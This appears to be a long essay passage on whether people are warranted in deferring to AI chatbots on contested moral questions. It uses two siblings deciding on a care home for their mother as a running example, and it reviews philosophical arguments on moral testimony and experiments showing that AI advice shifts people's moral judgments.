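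Warnings have a limited effect. In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students used the flight simulator, some alone and others in pairs. Those who learned about errors of omission and commission beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training. Students didn't reliably do better when they were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction, or when they had a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, perhaps because a warning about the aid's instructions can't prompt anyone when the aid gives none.

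A third remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this and other designs that force users to think in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits went mainly to people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. A company that competes for users has little reason to adopt a feature they dislike. Deciding first may also make people stick to their own answer when the AI's advice is better.

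Feedback looks promising after Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but they always combined it with rewards, so it is unclear which of the two helped. The combination raised accuracy by 22 points among people working alone, compared with 14 points among regular users with a faulty chatbot. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people trying harder on the puzzles, whether or not they had become more sceptical of the chatbot.

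Immediate feedback is only possible when somebody knows the answer. The gauges in the simulator were always accurate, the doctors' cases came with a scoring guide, and the bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer of five cents. Even in the teacher experiments, the researchers supplied evidence that contradicted the prediction. The siblings can find out whether the chatbot got the fee wrong or overlooked the blood pressure tablets, and if they don't try, "automation bias" describes their mistake well. But they can't call anyone to find out whether it gave the right weight to their mother's mornings in her own kitchen.

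## When deference on a contested question is warranted

Nobody can look up how much the mother's mornings in her kitchen should count, but the siblings might still have good reason to trust the chatbot's answer. One argument concludes that they don't, at least if they trust it because it seems neutral:

1. Deference is warranted only if a person has good reason to think the source is more likely to be right than they are.
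2. On contested questions about values, no agreed record of right answers exists to supply that reason.
3. Seeming neutral is not itself evidence of being right.

So people who defer on these questions because a source seems neutral do so without warrant.

The argument is about what to believe. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions, and asks what would be wrong with using it. Howell separates deferring in belief from deferring in action. For example, a man can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a belief about which shirt looks best. If the siblings follow the chatbot's recommendation just to end their quarrel, they don't need a reason to think it is right.

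The argument has a gap, because people often trust others without knowing their track record. It succeeds only if nothing else gives the brother good reason to trust the chatbot.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Even when a source is clearly more reliable, philosophers disagree about what to do with its answer. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority's directives should replace a person's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). This view, called preemption, rests largely on an argument from track records. If a source reliably does better than its users, they will tend to get worse results if they mix in their own opinions. Lange applies this argument to AI.

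Suppose a program that reads X-rays is right 90% of the time, a junior doctor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions they will disagree in 34% of cases, with the program right in 27% and the doctor right in 7%. If the doctor overrules the program whenever she feels strongly, she will be less accurate than if she always deferred to it, unless she is right in most of the cases where she overrules it.

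On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's judgment should count heavily but as one reason among others. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) points to cases in which a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. On the preemption view, a doctor who can see a fracture herself would have to base her belief in it only on the program's finding and not on what she sees. Lange thinks AI makes such problems worse. Users may assume that a successful program has already considered everything they know, and if the program gives no reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own has none left.

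Probability theory offers a way to combine the two. Suppose the brother thinks there is a 30% chance that his mother's blood pressure tablets are causing her falls, and a diagnostic program then answers that they are. The program is right 90% of the time either way, so it answers yes in 90% of cases where tablets are the cause and in 10% of cases where they aren't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 9, and

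new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

His old odds were 30 to 70. Multiplying by 9 gives 270 to 70, a probability of about 79%. If he had ignored his own estimate and used only the program's reliability, his answer would have been 90%. The lower figure is better if he knows something the program doesn't, such as that his mother often forgets her tablets. But if his 30% came from facts the program also used, he would be counting them twice.

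The same formula supports the claim that deference requires a source more reliable than oneself. The brother starts out 70% confident that the tablets are not to blame, so the program's contrary answer should change his mind only if the program is right more than 70% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise his confidence that the tablets are to blame from 30% to 39%. He can therefore give some weight to a source that is less reliable than he is, but he shouldn't adopt its answer.

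For the care home, the likelihood ratio is the chance that the chatbot recommends the move if the move is right, divided by the chance that it recommends the move if the move is wrong. The brother doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is, so he has no value for this ratio. If the chatbot recommends a home to nearly everyone whose mother has fallen twice, the ratio is close to 1 and its answer should barely change his view. He could guess a ratio, but his guess would depend on which moves he already thinks are right. His sister, who thinks most such moves are right, might guess a much higher ratio.

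### Trusting by default

Some philosophers would say that the brother doesn't need evidence of reliability. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley argued in the 1990s that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. This fits how people take directions from strangers. Howell adds that nobody could know anything if they first had to confirm each source's reliability through another source they had already confirmed.

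Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a default of this kind can't help when two people contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. On a contested judgment, informed people contradict each other by definition. The brother already faces this problem, because he and his sister have been arguing for a month.

Disagreement gives the brother reason to doubt himself as well as the chatbot, and Howell uses this to argue that disagreement can't explain what is wrong with moral deference in particular. But self-doubt alone doesn't give him reason to trust the chatbot. If he has no record of good judgment either, he has reason to be less sure that his mother should stay at home, but that doesn't give him reason to believe that she should move.

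### Judging an adviser without an answer key

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, and explains how a novice can check one without becoming an expert. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

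Waiting can settle some of the siblings' questions in the same way. In a year they will know whether their mother fell again and what the home cost. They may also learn whether she is glad she moved, which is better evidence than anything they have now. But she might like the home because she has got used to it, and they won't know how the year would have gone if she had stayed where she was. If she is safer but a little sadder, they will still have to decide how to weigh her safety against her happiness.

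Howell suggests another way to build a track record, which is to test an adviser on moral questions one can already answer, then trust it on those one can't. A chatbot that called it acceptable to let a child drown to save a pair of shoes would fail. Passing is much weaker evidence, because advisers who would disagree about the care home would all say to save the child, so the easy question can't help anyone choose between them.

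Deference is more likely to be warranted when an adviser works from the user's own values. Howell gives the example of someone who asks a priest whether to lie to their parents about how good they were as parents. The person believes in both honesty and honouring one's parents, and wants help from someone more practised at applying those beliefs. They can later reflect on whether they agree with the priest's answers, so the priest can build a track record, and a chatbot could do the same. But this works best for one person with fairly settled values, and the siblings have different values.

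Arguments remain useful on value-laden questions, but a person persuaded by an argument is no longer deferring. Goldman also describes a less direct use of arguments, in which a listener who can't follow a debate may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth manner is a poor sign of knowledge because people can learn it. This warning applies even more to chatbots, which can argue smoothly for whichever side the user requests.

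Credentials help least in deciding whom to defer to on contested moral questions, because no institution accredits people for being right about them. High user ratings are a poor substitute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people who rate a model's moral answers favourably are evaluating its outputs, which doesn't show that the model has moral understanding.

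Still, the siblings may not need a general moral expert. Hills (2013) notes in *Moral Testimony* that a person needs only someone with the right experience and good judgment on the matter at hand. A district nurse who has seen fifty families make this choice might qualify, even if she has no special insight into abortion or the death penalty. The siblings could have some reason to give her view weight even without an agreed list of right answers, so the claim that only such a list could supply a reason is too strong. However, the nurse's experience supports modest trust better than outright deference.

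### Five friends and one chatbot

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The number of followers is no extra evidence for the guru's view, because they would have agreed whether it was right or wrong. If five friends all told the brother that his mother should move, it would be natural for him to change his mind, but it would be a mistake if their agreement were like that of the followers.

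If five independent programs, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, all blamed the tablets, the brother's probability that the tablets were responsible would rise from 30% to more than 99.99%. If five friends had consulted the same program and passed on the same answer, it would rise only to 79%, as if he had heard from one friend. Even a friend who repeats only 80% of the program's answers adds no further evidence if she is as likely to repeat a false answer as a true one.

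Five friends who make the same recommendation after asking the same chatbot count as roughly one source. They may count for slightly more, because a model's answers vary and five matching ones suggest that the recommendation wasn't a fluke. A friend who checked the reasoning and would have rejected a bad answer also adds some evidence.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't always true. It may fail when a follower chose the guru carefully, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is worth following. Using a chatbot because it came with one's phone is weaker evidence that the chatbot is worth following.

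Asking five chatbots may not provide five independent opinions, since their makers train them on similar text in similar ways. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 models explained their moral reasoning and found little variation between models of different sizes and designs. Each model also gave nearly the same type of explanation across six dilemmas. Models that reason in the same style can still reach different verdicts, but the similarity is a reason not to treat their answers as independent when they agree.

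### Whether impartiality is evidence

A serious objection to the claim that seeming neutral is no evidence of being right is that bias causes mistakes, so a source without it should make fewer. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. When two experts disagree and only one has a known bias, he thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other more.

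Some philosophers hold that impartiality is part of what makes a moral judgment correct. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer would know every non-moral fact, vividly imagine how the act would affect everyone, have no special attachment to anyone, and be consistent. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser modelled partly on this observer, though theirs would work from the user's own values.

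A chatbot doesn't have to visit the mother and has no inheritance to protect, so it lacks the self-interest that may bias the siblings. But it can still have a learned slant. The chatbots that favoured whatever policy already existed had nothing to gain from the status quo, so a user who checked only for motives would have missed their bias.

Impartiality is also only one of the qualities Firth required. The chatbot knows about the mother only what her children have typed, and if the brother left out her second fall, it would be judging impartially from incomplete facts. Courts also require more than impartiality. When a judge steps aside because of a conflict of interest, the court replaces her with another judge, not a random stranger who has no stake in the case. Richard Brandt objected to Firth in the 1950s that even perfect observers might disagree. Two people who knew everything about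 the mother and favoured nobody could still weigh safety and independence differently.

All this concerns impartial sources, which people are poor at recognising. Users mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot was told to take their side as when it was told to condemn them. If people are as likely to see neutrality in a slanted answer as in a balanced one, their impression has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that an answer is balanced.

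The objection is right on one small point. If the brother knows that his sister wants to drive less, and has good evidence that the chatbot has no stake or slant, he has some reason to prefer its view to hers. But unless he has a stake too, he would need more than that to prefer its view to his own.

### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Many philosophers think something is wrong with moral deference even when the source is reliable. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Suppose she then gives up meat.

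Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in similar cases. Eleanor can't say whether she should also give up oysters, or eggs from a neighbour's hens, because she doesn't know whether the problem is suffering, killing or something else. She also isn't acting for the reasons that make her choice right. Hills compares her to a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him to.

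In 2011, Sarah McGrath raised a puzzle about why such cases seem odd. If moral questions have objectively right answers, as moral realists hold, it is unclear why asking an expert about morality should seem stranger than asking one about geography. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that it is odd to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself, and that on moral questions most other people are in that position. If so, deference would be odd for the same reason on any other subject, and Eleanor's mistake is deferring without good reason to think her friend is more likely to be right.

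A case from Howell suggests that reliability isn't the whole explanation. Someone with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should simply believe it again. But if he forgot his moral views and learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would seem strange for him to readopt the view on that basis, even with no special reason to distrust his former self. Howell traces the problem to character. A good person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and a belief taken on trust may come without the matching feelings and motives. Eleanor might believe that eating meat is wrong and feel nothing when she passes a slaughterhouse. Hills replies that her belief could be a first step, with the feelings and reasons coming later.

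David Enoch (2014) argues that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they should sometimes defer to someone who is more likely to be right. He thinks a person who insists on working everything out alone puts other people's interests at risk for the sake of their own understanding. Enoch agrees that moral deference seems suspect, and attributes this to the emotions involved. We want people to respond to an animal's suffering itself, for example, and not just to the information that something is wrong.

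Enoch's argument is persuasive, but it requires an expert. If nobody can tell whether the source is more reliable, deferring doesn't clearly reduce the risk. This is easy to miss in Eleanor's case because one of her options is safe. Few people think giving up meat is wrong, so she could minimise her risk by giving it up even if she knew nothing about her friend's judgment. The siblings have no safe option, because they could wrong their mother either by moving her or by leaving her at home.

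Other replies question how much Eleanor loses. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, argues that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony wouldn't bring a person closer to understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can even produce understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. Eleanor could ask her friend or a chatbot about the oysters and keep asking until she could answer for herself, at which point she would no longer be deferring.

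Deference may be most justified when someone knows their judgment is weak on a subject. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women tell him that a man's behaviour is sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. He has evidence that his judgment fails on this subject and that theirs is better. The brother might be in a similar position if he tends to avoid thinking about his mother's decline. But that would give him reason to listen to people who see her every week, including his sister, and not to a chatbot that has only his account.

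### Whether an AI can be an authority

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes an authority as someone in a substantially better position than another person to gain knowledge or understanding of a subject. A small advantage isn't enough, so someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority in this sense is also relative, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert.

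Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can fill this role. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. It proposes that a person who uses a system well can form a combined agent with it, and that this agent can be an authority. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) responds to a similar criticism by arguing that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) suggests avoiding the question by reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have a witness's intentions.

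For the siblings, the label matters less than the conditions for trusting whatever has it. Lange is willing to call some AI systems authorities, and thinks users should normally defer to them. But he would have users withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested.
- Evidence suggests that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
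- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

Although Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, it looks much like preemption with exceptions, since users simply defer when none of the four applies. On a contested judgment, the exceptions do apply. No test has established that a chatbot is right about care homes, informed people disagree with whatever it recommends, and the brother knows things about his mother that he never told it. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. His best candidates are narrow tools, such as programs that read medical images, which doctors can test against known diagnoses.

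Authorities also usually answer for their mistakes. Yang (2026) argues in *Against Moral Deference* that people can't hand their moral judgment over to artificial moral agents, because those agents can't bear responsibility, and that this will encourage people to keep thinking for themselves. The siblings would remain responsible for moving their mother, but people who remain responsible for a decision don't always think harder about it. Experiments in which people adopt a chatbot's moral recommendation count against Yang's prediction.

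### Advisers that ask questions

If nobody can confirm that a chatbot is reliable on contested questions, one solution is to use it in ways that don't depend on its reliability. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) notes that people can learn even from an uninformed or insincere source. In one of its examples, two colleagues have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in their new papers are wrong. One day the joke prompts one of them, a biologist, to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Her colleague knew nothing about it, but she could check the statistics herself.

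They worry that people who take moral advice without understanding it will lose moral skills through lack of practice, much as drivers who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. They therefore favour the Socratic adviser that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, which questions users instead of telling them what to do. It might ask the brother what would convince him that his mother was no longer safe at home, and the sister whether she would still want the move if she lived as far away as he does. The adviser doesn't need a record of right answers to ask these questions, because the siblings judge their own replies.

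A Socratic adviser would still influence users through the choice of questions it asks. A chatbot that asked three questions about falls and none about the kitchen would steer the family towards the home. Users may notice this less easily than a recommendation, since a question doesn't look like a position. The adviser can also help only people who are willing to answer its questions. Most people who bring a personal question to a chatbot ask for a verdict, and a brother and sister who have argued for a month may not want more questions.

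## How AI advice changes moral judgments

If asked a month earlier whether a chatbot should advise on their mother's future, the siblings might well have said no. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* reports similar reluctance among 446 British adults, of whom 40% found it unacceptable for AI to score people's moral traits and 26% found it acceptable.

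People are also wary of machines that only give advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the most good overall, even if this harmed a few people or put strangers ahead of family. They also expected AI to give this kind of advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human.

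These experiments measured what people think of machines as moral advisers. The results look quite different when researchers measure how people respond to the advice itself.

### Rating the advice

When people don't know who wrote a piece of moral advice, they often like advice from an AI as much as advice from an expert, or more. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested this with "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in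 moral reasoning", but also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who warns that such findings should be treated skeptically.

A high rating for correctness shows only that people agreed with the advice, and they may be rating the writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's explanations of why certain acts are wrong with explanations by undergraduates. They rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this lead to style. The same objection could apply to Dillion's study, where the human was a professional writer, though the reply doesn't address that study.

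In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce the difference in style between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's by showing GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. They also used only columns published after GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned Appiah's answers in training. In a pilot study, 17 ethicists and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online judged the advice without knowing its source. Those who saw single pieces of advice rated GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time, though among the experts alone the preference was too small to rule out chance.

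Appiah's explanation, as Terwiesch relayed it to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Being near that average would help the AI in any test that measures approval, because most raters will like an answer close to what most people already think. It would help less on a contested judgment, where the average may not be the right answer.

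The main experiment then tested how much the AI label matters. Each of 642 people considered five of the columns' dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time.

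Some of the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% may come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whom they would like advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Seeing good advice may also have helped people overcome a prejudice against AI. The further drop of about seven points is more reliable, since the two groups compared there differed only in whether they saw the labels. It suggests that an AI label makes people like the same moral advice slightly less.

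On four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than the first group had without reading any. These tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. On these, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract, which may disappoint people who want a verdict.

### Guessing who wrote it

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from the GPT-3.5 family, and collected a yes-or-no judgment and a written justification for each. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. Qian works at Google DeepMind, and Garcia and Palminteri work at European universities.

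Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more with the humans on scenarios with no moral stakes, but more with the AI on the hardest moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save five others. The greater agreement with the AI on these dilemmas was statistically significant only for the newer model.

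The pattern changed when the researchers sorted the answers by who participants thought had written them. People agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, whoever had really written them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it, particularly if they expected machines to reason coldly. Participants also tended to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing harms against benefits. Meincke and colleagues avoided the problem of relying on participants' guesses by deciding who saw the labels, and they also found a small penalty for AI.

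Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, and showed the rewritten answers to 77 new people. Correct guesses fell below 60%, and the preference for AI on the hardest dilemmas disappeared. This fits the complaint that people favor AI answers because the writing is polished. But in the original texts, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether people agreed with an answer, so it is unclear why the rewriting had this effect.

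### Pushing a man off a bridge

People can admire advice without changing their minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, measured influence directly in an experiment from May 2023. Participants considered a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before judging whether pushing the stranger would be right, they read an answer that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one life to save five.

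The researchers removed the argument from some of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". Afterward, 1,269 participants correctly identified both the advice and its source. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the man.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
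|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

These are very large effects for a few lines of text. The study had no comparison group without advice, but most people in other studies think the man should not be pushed, so the advice in favour of pushing him probably caused much of the difference. Neither the source of the advice nor the argument had a statistically significant effect.

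The moral advisor influenced people at least as much as ChatGPT did, so the experiment provides no evidence that machines have a special power over moral judgments. It also doesn't show that people considered ChatGPT neutral, because the researchers didn't ask participants how neutral they thought the source was. Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.91 for the moral advisor. A belief that ChatGPT was neutral could have made up for its lower authority, but it is also possible that neither authority nor neutrality mattered. "Moral advisor" is also a vague label, which could suggest a priest to one participant and a website to another.

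Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow the advice because it offers an easy way out of an unpleasant choice, and find reasons for following it afterwards. They note that among people who followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who got the same words from the moral advisor. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. If people need more convincing before they follow a chatbot, those who do will tend to be the ones who found its advice most plausible.

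If people followed ChatGPT's advice because it gave them an easy way out, as the researchers suggest, a coin might have worked nearly as well. A further study could test this by telling one group that a coin had chosen the recommendation. If that group's judgments shifted just as much, the influence would have little to do with trust in a source, and it would be hard to call it deference.

The experiment is also partly dated. The researchers note that ChatGPT had since learned to recognise the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side on it. Hardly anyone will ever face this dilemma, so people may lack settled views about it and be easier to sway with a recommendation. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, also found that moral judgments changed after advice from an artificial adviser. Its setting was more realistic, but it too used a single kind of trade-off and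 fixed recommendations.

### Laptops, uncles and potted plants

Landes and colleagues used dilemmas closer to those people bring to chatbots, such as whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band in concert. Each dilemma set a person's own interest against someone else's. In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o on six dilemmas. Half thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest thought it came from Frederick Shields, who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. Participants marked their judgments on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

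People who read selfish advice ended up about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT made no significant difference to this gap, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT). *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports a similar finding. People may sincerely say they trust a machine less and still be influenced by it just as much.

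The study found no significant difference between ChatGPT's influence and the philosopher's, but with 189 participants it could have missed a considerable one. The estimated difference was about 2 points, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 11 points in either direction.

The second study tested whether a chatbot's past performance matters. Its 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma about selling a laptop or a used car. They then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 and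 the useful version's at 38.

Both versions then appeared to give the same sensible advice on the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. The useless chatbot influenced them about as much as the useful one. Selfish and altruistic advice moved participants' answers about 24 points apart when it came from the useful chatbot and about 29 when it came from the useless one, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants still said they would be less willing to follow the useless chatbot's advice.

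This result is troubling because these people had good evidence that the chatbot was a poor adviser. If they adopted its recommendation because it came from the chatbot, their deference was unwarranted. But the advice on the laptop came with sensible reasons, and perhaps people found them convincing.

The third study checked this by varying the reasons but not the recommendation. All 663 participants used the useful chatbot, which recommended the selfish option. Across the groups that got sensible reasons or none, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, about 8 points towards the selfish end. Answers moved by about 7 points among people who got no reasons. The averages suggest a shift of about 10 among those who got sensible reasons, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this difference from chance. Sensible reasons may have added a little to the shift, but most of it occurred without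 them.

The best sign of deference in these experiments is that people changed their judgments after advice that gave no reasons. This evidence is imperfect because some people may have thought of reasons of their own, and some may have changed their judgments because they were answering the same question a second time. The study had no group that answered twice without advice.

The people who read absurd reasons moved about 7 points in the altruistic direction, away from the advice. The researchers hadn't predicted this and urge caution about it. They think people check only whether advice "seems good enough". The second study fits this idea, since people there seem to have judged the advice itself and paid little attention to the chatbot's record. But no study gave people a recommendation without reasons from a chatbot they already knew to be useless, which would be the hardest test of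 whether they defer without good reason.

Most participants said the chatbot hadn't affected their answers, and they tended to reject the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. People who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers hadn't shifted significantly more. So someone like the brother might sincerely believe that an argument had persuaded him when a bare recommendation would have had much the same effect.

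The advice shifted answers by an average of 8 points on a 100-point scale. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about moral deference, because the average answer stayed on the altruistic side and people largely kept their original views. The participants also didn't risk disappointing a real relative. The researchers didn't follow them up, and they suspect that the changes may be short-lived. But each person read only a few sentences of advice, and a long conversation with a chatbot could have more influence.

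### Verdicts most people would reject

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about a line's length if everyone else in the room has just given it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted his method to moral dilemmas. Their 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem.

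On 12 of the dilemmas, three groups of participants heard a scripted verdict that went against common moral views before they answered. The first group heard it from actors on a video call who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same verdict. The second heard it from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. The third heard the voice add a sentence or two of justification, for example that one option would save more lives. A control group answered without hearing any verdicts.

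The researchers measured how far each group's answers were from those they expected conforming participants to give, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The difference between the two AI groups was large (d = 0.80), but the difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant.

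People seem to have conformed to the group partly for show. In the group condition, 56% of the answers they gave aloud differed from those they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. One participant who had heard the AI's verdicts without reasons said in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI with reasons genuinely changed people's moral judgments. The match between spoken and written answers is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the answers of someone who ignored the AI would also match.

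A bigger problem with the scores is that the paper describes the predicted answers as derived from the control group. The researchers presumably mean the opposite of what the control group chose, since otherwise a low score would show independence and the main finding would be reversed. Because of this ambiguity, and because each group had only about 40 people, the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

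If the result is right, it appears to contradict the other experiments, where reasons made little difference. The oddness of the verdicts may explain this. When a machine recommends selling a laptop to the highest bidder, people can see why someone might do it without being told. When it recommends something most people find wrong, listeners may assume it has malfunctioned unless it gives reasons. Some participants who heard verdicts without reasons said that the AI must be undertrained, while those who heard reasons were more likely to describe it as logical and well informed about ethics. The "seems good enough" idea would predict this. It doesn't explain why Krügel and colleagues could get most people to approve of pushing a man off a bridge without giving any argument, although their participants saw only one verdict and Venerina's heard a dozen strange ones.

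### When an AI and a human disagree

Most of these experiments gave people a single adviser, but people facing a contested question may hear from several who contradict each other. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* is the researchers' own account of two experiments on how people choose between an AI and a human who disagree. The experiments used justified defection, a case that many people are reluctant to judge, in which someone refuses to help a person who has a reputation for not helping others. In this version, an employee refuses to help a selfish colleague.

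Most participants rated the refusal as close to neutral. In the first experiment, they then saw a manager's verdict that it was good or bad. Whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference to their acceptance of the verdict. In the second, they saw two managers disagree. The managers were a human and an AI, two humans, or two AIs.

People favoured the AI over the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They favoured neither when the verdicts were reversed, although a general preference for machines should have appeared there too. They also showed no clear preference when two humans or two AIs disagreed, so a general preference for the more lenient verdict can't explain the result. With several pairings compared, the one positive finding could be a fluke.

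The researchers suggest that a human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. People make the same inference about motives when they trust an AI over an executive to enforce labour standards. If the researchers are right, perceived neutrality helps a machine mainly when people would suspect a human of a bad motive for the same verdict. They didn't measure what motives participants saw, so they offer this explanation only as a possibility.

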